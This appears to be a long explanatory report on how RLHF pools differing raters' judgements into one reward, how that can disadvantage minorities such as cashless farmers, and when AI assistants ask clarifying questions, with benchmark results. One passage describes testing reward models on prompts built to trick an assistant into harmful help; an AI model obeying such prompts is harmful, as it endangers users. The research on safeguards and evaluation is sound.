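In this district, the useful thing to know about a farmer is her finances, which a soil test can't measure. In the Nigerian maize trial, only farmers in the wealthier half of the sample increased their fertilizer use. Nutrient Expert had based its targets on a yield of more than 5 tonnes a hectare, when farmers were harvesting 2. With RiceAdvice, the agent and the farmer take her finances into account and choose a target together, usually about a tonne above her normal yield. This may be one reason rice farmers could profit from the advice without spending more on fertilizer.

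The case for tailoring is also stronger where farmers already use a lot of fertilizer. Maertens and colleagues cite a review of 61 on-farm studies, nearly all from Asia, in which site-specific advice cut fertilizer use by 10 percent and raised yields by 12 percent on average. Following such advice saves money for a farmer who uses too much, so a lack of cash does not stop her. These were field trials, though, so ordinary farmers may gain less.

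A simple rule sometimes lets farmers tailor advice to their own crops. Researchers in Bangladesh gave rice farmers basic instructions and a chart for judging from leaf colour whether the crop needed more nitrogen. Every farmer received the same chart and used it to decide how much urea to apply to her own rice. According to Assefa and colleagues, these farmers used 8 percent less urea with no loss of yield.

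## How AI training combines the judgements of different people

Tailored advice to farmers depends on recorded facts about the field, which come from an agent, a laboratory or a map. Developers of AI assistants also learn from many people in different circumstances, but they usually record almost nothing about those people. When people disagree because their circumstances differ, training combines their judgements into a single score for each answer.

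### From comparisons to an assistant

A newly trained language model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers first train it on examples of good answers. Most then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains the model to give the kinds of responses that people preferred when comparing answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure.

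The model writes two answers to the same request and a person, the rater, picks the better one. The developer stores the request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. After collecting many comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

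P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Plant scientists use this formula to compare two varieties. An answer's score corresponds to the logarithm of a variety's worth. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

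The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(*kr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *k* is larger when the developer sets a weaker penalty.

When a developer stores a rater's comparison of two answers, it leaves out facts about the rater. A rater may prefer an answer because she is short of money, but the reward model receives only the text. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's invented example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback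 from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most students a little reading but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives across everyone who judged.

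This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the recorded comparisons. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that won most often must have the highest score. Halpern and colleagues trace this property to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The proof that RLHF follows the Borda rule assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so the score of one answer affects the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can make the fitted model rank B above A even when every rater prefers A, if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. In practice, RLHF therefore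 follows the Borda rule only approximately.

### What the vote does to farmers without cash

Suppose the farmers in the invented district act as raters and compare three pieces of advice, each judging by her own circumstances. The 75 percent with cash prefer the full package, then the small dose, then buying nothing. The 25 percent without cash prefer the small dose, then nothing, then the package. The Borda count of each piece of advice here is the sum of its win rates against the other two.

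| Advice | Beats full package | Beats small dose | Beats nothing | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full package | – | 75% | 75% | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| Small dose | 25% | – | 100% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | – | 0.25 | 0 |

The assistant therefore learns to recommend the full package to everyone. The fitted scores imply that 90 percent of farmers would rather buy the package than buy nothing, but only 75 percent would. The scores also don't show that a quarter of the raters ranked the package last.

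The last step of training can turn this narrow lead into a large one. If the assistant initially gave each piece of advice equally often, training with *k* = 1 would make it recommend the package 56 percent of the time and the small dose 37 percent. With *k* = 5, it would recommend the package 89 percent of the time.

If a share *p* of the raters have cash, the package scores 2*p* and the small dose scores 2 − *p*, so the package wins when *p* is above two-thirds. But the package has a higher average payoff than the small dose only when *p* is above about 73 percent. In a district where 70 percent have cash, the package would win by 1.4 to 1.3, although the small dose has the higher average payoff. The scores don't reflect that farmers without cash lose more from the package than the others gain.

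The two-thirds threshold also depends on how the developer handles disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. Training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. Under this rule, the package wins if more than half of the raters have cash. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also follows pairwise majorities when a single person judges each comparison.

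Over-sampling one group can do more damage than the voting rule. Suppose only half of the farmers in a district have cash, but three-quarters of the raters do because the developer recruited them online. The scores are the same as in the table, so the assistant recommends the package. Farmers who follow this advice lose 10 on average, whereas the small dose would have earned them 40. Hiring more raters through the same website would not correct this.

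The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the model writes "buy nothing" in three wordings, every rater prefers the small dose to all three, and it wins overall by 3.25 to 3. The advice changes even though no rater has changed her mind. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that near-duplicates can shift the scores in standard training, and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others.

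Raters may also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 60 percent have cash and everyone is honest, the small dose beats the package by 1.4 to 1.2. But if the raters with cash pretend they would rather buy nothing than use a small dose, the small dose's count falls to 0.8 and the package wins.

### Who supplies the judgements

Developers disclose little about the people whose judgements they use to train AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that these judgements have often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, who do not represent the world's population. They studied survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. About 49 percent asked for truthfulness, and every other value came up in less than a quarter of the answers. People meant different things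 by truthfulness, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Everyone in the survey was an English-speaking crowdworker, so views worldwide probably vary more.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested what happens when one group of raters outnumbers another. They had the language model GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, trained a single reward model on both groups' choices, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

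| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the reward model was already no more accurate for the minority than a coin toss. Real groups probably agree more often than these simulated ones, which would make the drop in accuracy smaller.

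### Recording where a judgement was made

Tricot, the method in which each farmer ranks three varieties, uses the same family of models but stores each ranking with the farm's location and planting date. This allowed Van Etten and colleagues to discover that some beans did better where nights were warm. A developer could similarly record whether each rater had cash and fit a separate reward model for each group. In the invented district, the assistant would then recommend the package to farmers with cash and the small dose to the rest.

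But the assistant would also need information about whether the user has cash. An extension service has the farm's location when it recommends a bean, while an assistant often has no information about the user's finances. Tricot farmers rank varieties after growing them for a season, whereas an AI rater usually judges an answer by reading it, before anyone has acted on it. Raters might favor a confident explanation of the full package even if they would regret buying it.

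### What comparisons cannot show

Even complete and honest rankings do not show how much each person stands to gain or lose. A farmer who would lose 120 on the package and one who would lose 1,000 both rank it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the best answers on average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the error in estimating average rewards can be arbitrarily large even with only two people and two answers.

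Inconsistent choices reveal a little about how much people care, because a rater who barely minds which answer she gets will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this helps, using a number, β, for how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, someone choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one more than 99 percent of the time. At this β, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average benefit. For the Borda rule, a formula in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a guarantee of about 20 percent. These figures describe the worst possible mix of preferences, and ordinary disagreements will usually reduce the benefit much less. However, Gölz and colleagues found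 that standard RLHF can do far worse than these figures when training penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

Asking each rater more than one question helps a developer tell indifference from disagreement. If half of a group's answers favour A and half favour B, either the raters do not care or they are split into two camps. When the same people answer again, those who do not care will often switch, while those in camps will mostly repeat their answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to estimate the types of rater and how common each is, though the proofs assume that preferences are fairly simple. The developer has to record which answers came from the same person, but does not need that person's name or income.

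### Changing the voting rule

Developers can also choose a different rule for combining the judgements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that machine-learning systems often apply voting rules that nobody has examined. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the measure of error used in training makes the reward model follow other known voting rules.

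The best-studied alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, trains the assistant without a reward model, towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. If one answer beats every other, the assistant always gives that answer, but it varies its answers if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gölz and colleagues show that the method achieves the best possible guarantee, about 40 percent at β = 5.

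Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, favour this approach because it respects majorities. In their example, three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. RLHF would choose red, although three of the five like blue best. If blue stands for the full package, red for the small dose and green for buying nothing, these are the preferences of a district where 60 percent of farmers have cash. There the package earns 12 on average and the small dose 40, so RLHF's choice, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to, would be better for farmers. Nash learning would recommend the package whenever more than half of the raters had cash. Its worst-case guarantee is better than RLHF's, but it would give worse advice in this district.

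### Keeping track of disagreement

Other methods are meant to preserve the differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a range of possible scores, wide where judgements conflict and narrow where they agree. They tested this on a set of comparisons in which half of the raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. The reward models were not given these instructions, which were therefore hidden context. The researchers then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help.

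| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness judgements only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, single score | 25% | 68% |
| Both, range of scores, using the low end | 13% | 66% |

Using the low end of the range cut failures almost in half with little loss of helpfulness. A model that used the middle of the range instead failed more often than the single-score model. These tests covered only the reward models, not assistants trained with them.

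In the farming example, this cautious rule could favour the small dose, because the low end of the package's range would reflect the judgements of farmers without cash. The rule would not fix the college-admissions assistant. The low end of the range for an answer about the Pell Grant reflects the wealthier majority's mild dislike, so the rule would rate that answer even lower. A wide range could still prompt the developer to find out why people disagreed.

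Chakraborty and colleagues instead protect whichever group the assistant serves worst. Their method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices, retrains the models and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two equal groups, the method sorted them all correctly by the fourth round. The method then trains the assistant towards the answers preferred by the group with the lowest score at that point.

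In one test, this assistant's answers beat the original model's 57.5 percent of the time for the larger group and 60 percent for the smaller. An assistant trained with a single reward model, with the larger group outnumbering the smaller ten to one, won 55 and 45 percent of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, so the 15-point improvement for the smaller group is promising but imprecise.

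Protecting the worst-off group would mean recommending the small dose in the invented district, but this assumes that the developer can compare the two groups' scores. Adding 10 points to all of one group's scores doesn't change any of the predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off.

A *steerable* model adapts to each user. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first looks for a few main directions in which people's preferences differ. A new user then compares a few examples, and her choices determine how much weight each direction gets. An earlier method, *variational preference learning*, also adapts to the user but needs to know which training judgements came from the same rater. Kalra's team report that their method works with anonymous data, predicts new users' choices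 better and takes less computation to train. They tested it on simulated tasks such as driving and controlling a robot arm, so it is unclear how well it would work in a language assistant.

Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Developers could instead have the assistant show several answers or write a compromise between them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that these methods had not yet reached widely available models.

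### When pooling works

Many questions have one right answer. If an assistant converts a fertilizer dose from kilograms per hectare to grams per plant, a rater who prefers the wrong result has made a mistake, and pooling her judgement with others' will usually correct it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, the fitted reward ranks answers correctly by their average benefit. Much of what people ask an assistant is probably closer to the fertilizer conversion than to the choice between the package and the small dose.

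Other questions have several good answers, so choosing one may do little harm. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether answers to 107 questions about local life and values were acceptable, with three participants judging three answers to each question. For 79 percent of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, so training towards a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. But participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same result for about 80 percent of questions. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their disagreements reflected local differences. Even the date of Malaysia's independence can have two reasonable answers, 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the wider federation.

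People sometimes record preferences they barely hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no settled view, and that their answers change with the wording. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A method that adapts to each rater would treat such random answers as personal taste. Yet removing inconsistent raters can skew the sample if some groups find the questions less clear than others do. Even a sincere answer may not predict what someone will do. Many Busia farmers planned to use fertilizer the next season and then did not.

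The best defence of pooled training is that the reward model scores each answer together with the request, so the Borda result applies to each request separately. If a farmer writes that she has no cash until harvest, a rater with plenty of savings can still see that the small dose suits the farmer better, and the assistant can learn this without any record of the rater's finances. This works only if the training data include enough requests that mention such limits and raters judge the answers from the user's position, not their own. The pooled vote then mainly determines what the assistant tells a farmer who doesn't mention her cash.

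## What users leave unsaid and when an assistant should ask

A farmer who asks an AI assistant about fertilizer may have no cash and not mention it. If she didn't think to mention it, the assistant can find out with one question, but if she is ashamed of a debt, she may answer falsely.

### Four reasons for leaving something out

| Why the fact is missing | Farming example | Other example |
|---|---|---|
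| The user thinks it is obvious | A farmer asks when to plant but does not mention that she has no irrigation, because nobody nearby has any | A man asks for a dinner recipe but does not mention that he has only one hotplate |
| The user does not know it matters | A farmer asks how much fertilizer to buy but does not mention the manure she spread last year | A woman asks what to take for a blocked nose but does not mention her high blood pressure, which some decongestants make worse |
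| The user does not know the fact | A farmer does not know that her soil is acidic | A tenant asks whether he can sublet a room but does not know what his lease says |
| The user prefers not to say | A farmer does not want to admit that she owes money to the seed dealer | A man asks for help with a budget but hides his gambling debts |

People who leave out a fact because it seems obvious will readily confirm it when asked. But a user who doesn't know that a fact matters may omit it from even a long description, so the adviser has to ask about it specifically. Asking a farmer about her soil's acidity doesn't help if she has never had it tested. She needs a test, or advice that works whatever the acidity. With the farmer who owes the seed dealer money, a direct question may even do harm, because the answer may be false and an adviser who believes it will be more confident in the wrong advice.

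### How extension officers find out

In March 2025 the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) held focus groups in Malawi with about 30 field extension officers from seven African countries. The researchers wanted to know how officers work out the needs of farmers they know little about, so that developers could train AI advisers to do the same. In *Grounding AI in practice*, Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju report that officers usually begin with greetings and small talk. They may drink tea with farmers, or pray or dance with them at meetings. Then they ask a question, listen, and base the next question on the answer. This helps them deal with vague requests and notice difficulties that farmers don't put into words.

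Officers also speak more formally to older people and community leaders. They often approach a woman farmer when her husband is present, or leave the conversation to a woman agent. Including the husband may be good manners, but his presence could stop the woman from mentioning money or plans he doesn't know about.

The tea and small talk probably help most with facts people prefer not to share. But the focus groups recorded only what officers said they do, and did not test whether farmers got better advice as a result. Davis and colleagues also list short visits and generic advice among the common failings of extension, so many officers presumably have little time for such conversations.

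### What happens when people consult a chatbot

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with the help of a language model and some without. The three models did well when they handled the scenarios alone, but people who used them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. A later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the study as finding that people and models exchanged incomplete information and that people had trouble using the models' suggestions. Participants more likely left details out because they did not know which ones mattered than because they were embarrassed, since the illnesses were invented.

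Medical training does not guarantee a better result. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues (2024), described in the same summary, a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although it performed strongly on its own.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023 for their study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave 322 owners, chosen at random, an AI business mentor that ran on GPT-4 and could be messaged on WhatsApp. The other 318 received links to standard training guides.

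The researchers instructed the mentor to learn about the business first and then offer three to five strategies. They also advised the owners to describe their situation in detail. A farmer, for example, should mention her crops, the size of her plot and any drought instead of only asking how to make more money. Even so, the average question was only about 14 words long.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were weaker at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with the mentor. Those with stronger businesses may have done over 15 percent better, though the statistical evidence for this gain is weaker than for the loss.

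Stronger and weaker business owners asked the mentor similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* describes stronger owners who used the mentor to plan for power cuts or to add gaming accessories to a cybercafe. Weaker owners more often cut prices or advertised. About 41 percent of weaker owners without the mentor reported making these changes, and access to it raised the share by 12 percentage points.

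Discounts and advertising cannot be bad for every business, since 55 percent of the stronger owners in the control group used them. Whether a discount pays depends on the profit margin. A shop that buys goods for 80 shillings and sells them for 100 must double its sales to earn the same profit after a 10 percent discount, while a shop that buys them for 40 needs to sell only 20 percent more. An owner who asks a 14-word question is unlikely to mention the margin. Otis and colleagues did not compare a mentor that asked about margins with one that did not, so their trial does not show whether asking would have prevented the losses.

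### What a question is worth

An adviser should ask a question when the expected improvement in the advice is greater than the cost to the user. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule, which comes from decision theory, to AI assistants:

Net value of a question = expected payoff after the answer − expected payoff of advising now − cost of asking

If the benefit of several questions outweighs their burden on the user, the assistant asks the one with the highest net value. The burden includes the user's time and patience and any loss of privacy.

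In the invented district where 75 percent of farmers have cash, the best uniform advice earns 45 on average. If the adviser asks each farmer whether she has cash and every answer is correct, the average rises to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85, so the question is worth 40 before subtracting the cost of asking. If 10 percent of the answers are wrong in both groups, the averages are lower:

- With cash: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94
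- Without cash: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−120) = 24
- All farmers: 0.75 × 94 + 0.25 × 24 = 76.5

The question is now worth 76.5 − 45 = 31.5. Its value also depends on how sure the adviser already was.

| Farmers with cash | Best advice without asking | Value if all answers are right | Value if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Small dose | 15 | 1.5 |
| 50% | Small dose | 30 | 19 |
| 75% | Full package | 40 | 31.5 |
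| 95% | Full package | 8 | 1.5 |
| 99% | Full package | 1.6 | 0 |

If the question takes time and trouble worth 5 to each farmer, an adviser who expects 10 percent of answers to be wrong should ask it only in the second and third districts. In the last district, a farmer who says she has no cash is probably mistaken. The adviser should recommend the package there whatever she answers, so asking has no value.

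Errors may also be concentrated in one group. If farmers with cash always answer correctly but 40 percent of those without cash are too proud to say they have none, asking the question in the original district is worth 24. One answer in ten is still wrong overall, but every error now gives a farmer without cash the ruinous package.

People seem to follow a similar logic in conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose if they knew everything. On this account, uncertainty is most likely to prompt a question when a mistake would have serious consequences.

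Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates whether a question is worth asking. It lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much they would improve the result. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did slightly worse than the new one. Language models played all the users, so real people might answer less clearly or lose patience sooner.

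The assistant asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answer afterwards, because a correction supplies the same information. This makes sense when someone asks about a film and gets an answer about the wrong version, or when a farmer gets advice about the wrong crop. But if the assistant recommends the wrong fertilizer, the farmer finds out only after she has spent the money.

### Whether assistants ask

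Missing facts can make an assistant's answers much less accurate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B on three sets of medical questions. The model answered 58 to 69 percent correctly with limited information about the patient, and 86 to 91 percent with full information.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models almost always answered, and none of the ten asked for clarification on more than about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers because raters find them more useful.

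All ten models are old, and newer ones ask more readily when the task makes asking an explicit option. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 cases about patient safety in which a needed fact was missing. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models averaged about one question per case, as they should have. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash often did not ask, and specialised medical models almost never did. The small model Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts.

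*KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks, each with a list of questions that a careful clinician must ask. To pass a task, a model had to ask every question on its list, make the right diagnosis and take every necessary action.

| Model | Essential questions asked | Correct diagnosis | Passed the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.1% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 86.2% | 16.8% |
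| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 82.3% | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4% | 90.7% | 28.8% |

OpenAI's newer models diagnosed much better than GPT-4.1 but did not ask more of the essential questions. Claude Opus 5.5 asked fewer of them than Opus 5. Even a model that scores 88 percent can often miss an essential question. If it asked each one 88 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would ask all five in a five-question case only about half the time.

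Models are less consistent about asking questions when the user's request does not sound medical. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that models were most likely to act without asking about the patient's health when she wanted something routine, such as a medication refill. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models questioned patients thoroughly in one case and acted too early in the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on safety and workflow but passed only 36 percent of the tests of how it assessed urgency, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60 percent. A patient most needs the assistant to ask about her health when she only wants a refill, because she has no reason to think that a new symptom matters.

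Longer reasoning does not necessarily lead a model to ask for clarification. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer about ambiguous questions, it asked for very few clarifications and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

An instruction can get an assistant to ask questions before it gives advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on four invented cases. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered anything. Several of these replies also contained questions, but the patient could ignore them because they already had the advice. With an instruction to ask first, none of the 12 replies began with advice. The instruction was less effective at getting the models to ask the right questions. When a patient first mentioned vomiting,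 none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication without the instruction, and only one did with it.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites an earlier test, MediQ, in which prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Training them to ask may work better. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trained models in conversations with a simulated user who revealed only what the models explicitly asked for, and reports that they asked better questions and gave more correct answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as substantially better at asking for relevant context. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI also reports that the model failed to ask for context less often than physicians who wrote replies to the same conversations. But a doctor writing a reply cannot see the patient or wait for an answer,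 as she could in an appointment.

An assistant can ask a question and give brief advice in the same reply. For vague symptoms, *CARE-Bench* (2026) recommends a targeted question with a brief safety precaution, so that a patient who stops replying has at least received the warning.

### Whether the advice is safe for the person asking

Advice can look safe to a reader who knows nothing about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. Professionals in these fields had written profiles of people with low, medium or high vulnerability who might ask such questions. A highly vulnerable person might have large debts, a chronic illness and nobody to help. Another language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first without seeing the profile and then with it.

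When the judge did not see the user's profile, it scored the answers at about 5, or "safe". When it did, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. The researchers then added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. With five facts, the score for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, which was still about a point lower than when the judge did not see the profile.

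Users and professionals largely agreed on which facts to include. When both ranked a list of 14 facts, their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. This agreement may not mean that people know what to mention unprompted, because these users were choosing from a list and real users have to think of the facts themselves. An assistant could show a user such a list and ask which items apply to her.

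Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 conversations, they could build a profile of the user from earlier conversations, and they had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate ChatGPT's health advice with and without that profile. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. The share rated high-risk rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points, since heavy lifting, for example, is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone recovering from surgery.

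These figures are a language model's risk ratings, and nobody checked whether users came to harm. Including a list of illnesses may also have biased the model toward finding problems. Still, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 128 of the conversations rated high-risk without a profile and found a specific fault in every one.

In these conversations, the share of high-risk answers, judged without profiles, rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the sample for that model was small. The rise may have occurred because newer models refuse less often or because people began to bring them harder problems.

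### Other ways to handle a missing fact

Instead of asking, an assistant can give *conditional advice*, which tells the user what to do in each case. It could tell a maize farmer, "If you cannot irrigate, wait until the maize has come up before buying top dressing." In the invented district, it could advise a farmer to buy the package if she can pay for it without borrowing and still hire help with the weeding, and otherwise to use the small dose. If every farmer applies this advice correctly, it is worth the full 40, the same as a perfectly answered question. Farmers with debts also do not have to admit to them.

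Conditional advice works less well when the user doesn't know which case she is in, for example when a farmer doesn't know how acidic her soil is. It also becomes unmanageable when many facts matter, because five yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations. An assistant can then ask about the one or two facts that matter most and state conditions for the rest.

An assistant can also offer several options and say what each one requires. The Kenyan business mentor offered three to five strategies at a time, and the weaker owners' losses suggest that a list alone is not enough. An owner choosing between a discount and a new product needs to know that the discount requires a healthy margin and the new product requires money for stock, so that she can rule out what doesn't suit her business.

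A cheap, reversible trial can uncover a fact that nobody knows, as when a farmer learns something about her soil by trying a new fertilizer on a few rows. But a small trial can hide a shortage of cash or labour. A farmer who could not afford the full package may easily pay for a tenth of it and weed that part of the field herself. The trial would succeed, and she might then borrow for the whole field and lose money.

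An assistant with stored memory can ask a question once and use the answer many times. If a question places a burden of 5 on the user and the answer improves ten later conversations, the burden is only 0.5 per conversation. This works well for facts that rarely change, such as an allergy or the size of a farm. A stored answer about cash can go out of date, because a farmer who had plenty after the harvest may have none at planting time. A profile can also describe the wrong person. In Nigeria, 11 percent of women's health conversations with ChatGPT were about a dependent, such as a child, whose illnesses and medicines differ from the user's own.

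An assistant may have the information it needs and still not use it well. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, users had usually already mentioned the relevant ulcer, surgery or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT used this history to adjust its tone and content but did not add warnings or suggest seeing a doctor.

Referring the user to a person is best when the missing fact requires an examination, or when a mistake could be serious and hard to correct quickly. In 56 of the 128 high-risk conversations, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how urgent the problem was. But a referral helps only if the user can reach someone. Most farmers never meet an extension agent, and many patients live far from a clinic, so the assistant should also say what to do in the meantime.

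### Too many questions, stereotypes and private data

An assistant that tries to remove all uncertainty will ask about things that do not affect the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant with versions that asked whatever would reveal the most about the user's intent. With GPT-5.4-mini, these versions were about as accurate on ambiguous questions but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. People also differ in how much effort they want to make. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) therefore proposes training assistants to stay within the amount of effort each user chooses to make.

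An assistant can guess from the user's sex, name or writing style instead of asking, but this can be unfair even when the guess is right on average. Suppose half the farmers in the invented district are women, and 90 percent of the men have cash but only 60 percent of the women do. Recommending the package to every man and the small dose to every woman raises the average payoff from 45 to 59. That gain of 14 is about a third of what the assistant would add by asking every farmer and getting accurate answers. The women with cash, who are the majority of women, would each earn 40 instead of 100 because other women lack cash. The men without cash would still get the ruinous package.

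Models change their medical advice according to who the patient is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) of more than 1.7 million model answers, in which changing the patient's social or demographic description while the clinical facts stayed the same altered the models' recommendations on urgency, tests and referrals. Some of these details are medically relevant, since age affects the risk of many diseases. But a patient's income is a poor guide to whether she needs a scan, and if the cost may be a problem, an assistant can ask her about it.

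Asking has its own risk, because the answers may end up in a stored profile. A record of someone's illnesses and debts can help an assistant protect her, but it could also help an insurer or a lender decide against her. Davis and colleagues warn that farmers can be exploited when advice is tied to the sale of inputs. A dealer who knew which farmers had cash could use that to sell them more than they need. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest keeping profiles on the user's own device, letting them expire or leaving them under her control. An assistant can also ask for less. To choose between the package and the small dose, it needs to know whether the farmer can pay for the package without borrowing and still hire help with the weeding, but not her income, her bank balance or the name of the person she owes.

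## AI advisers for farmers: how they work and what has been measured

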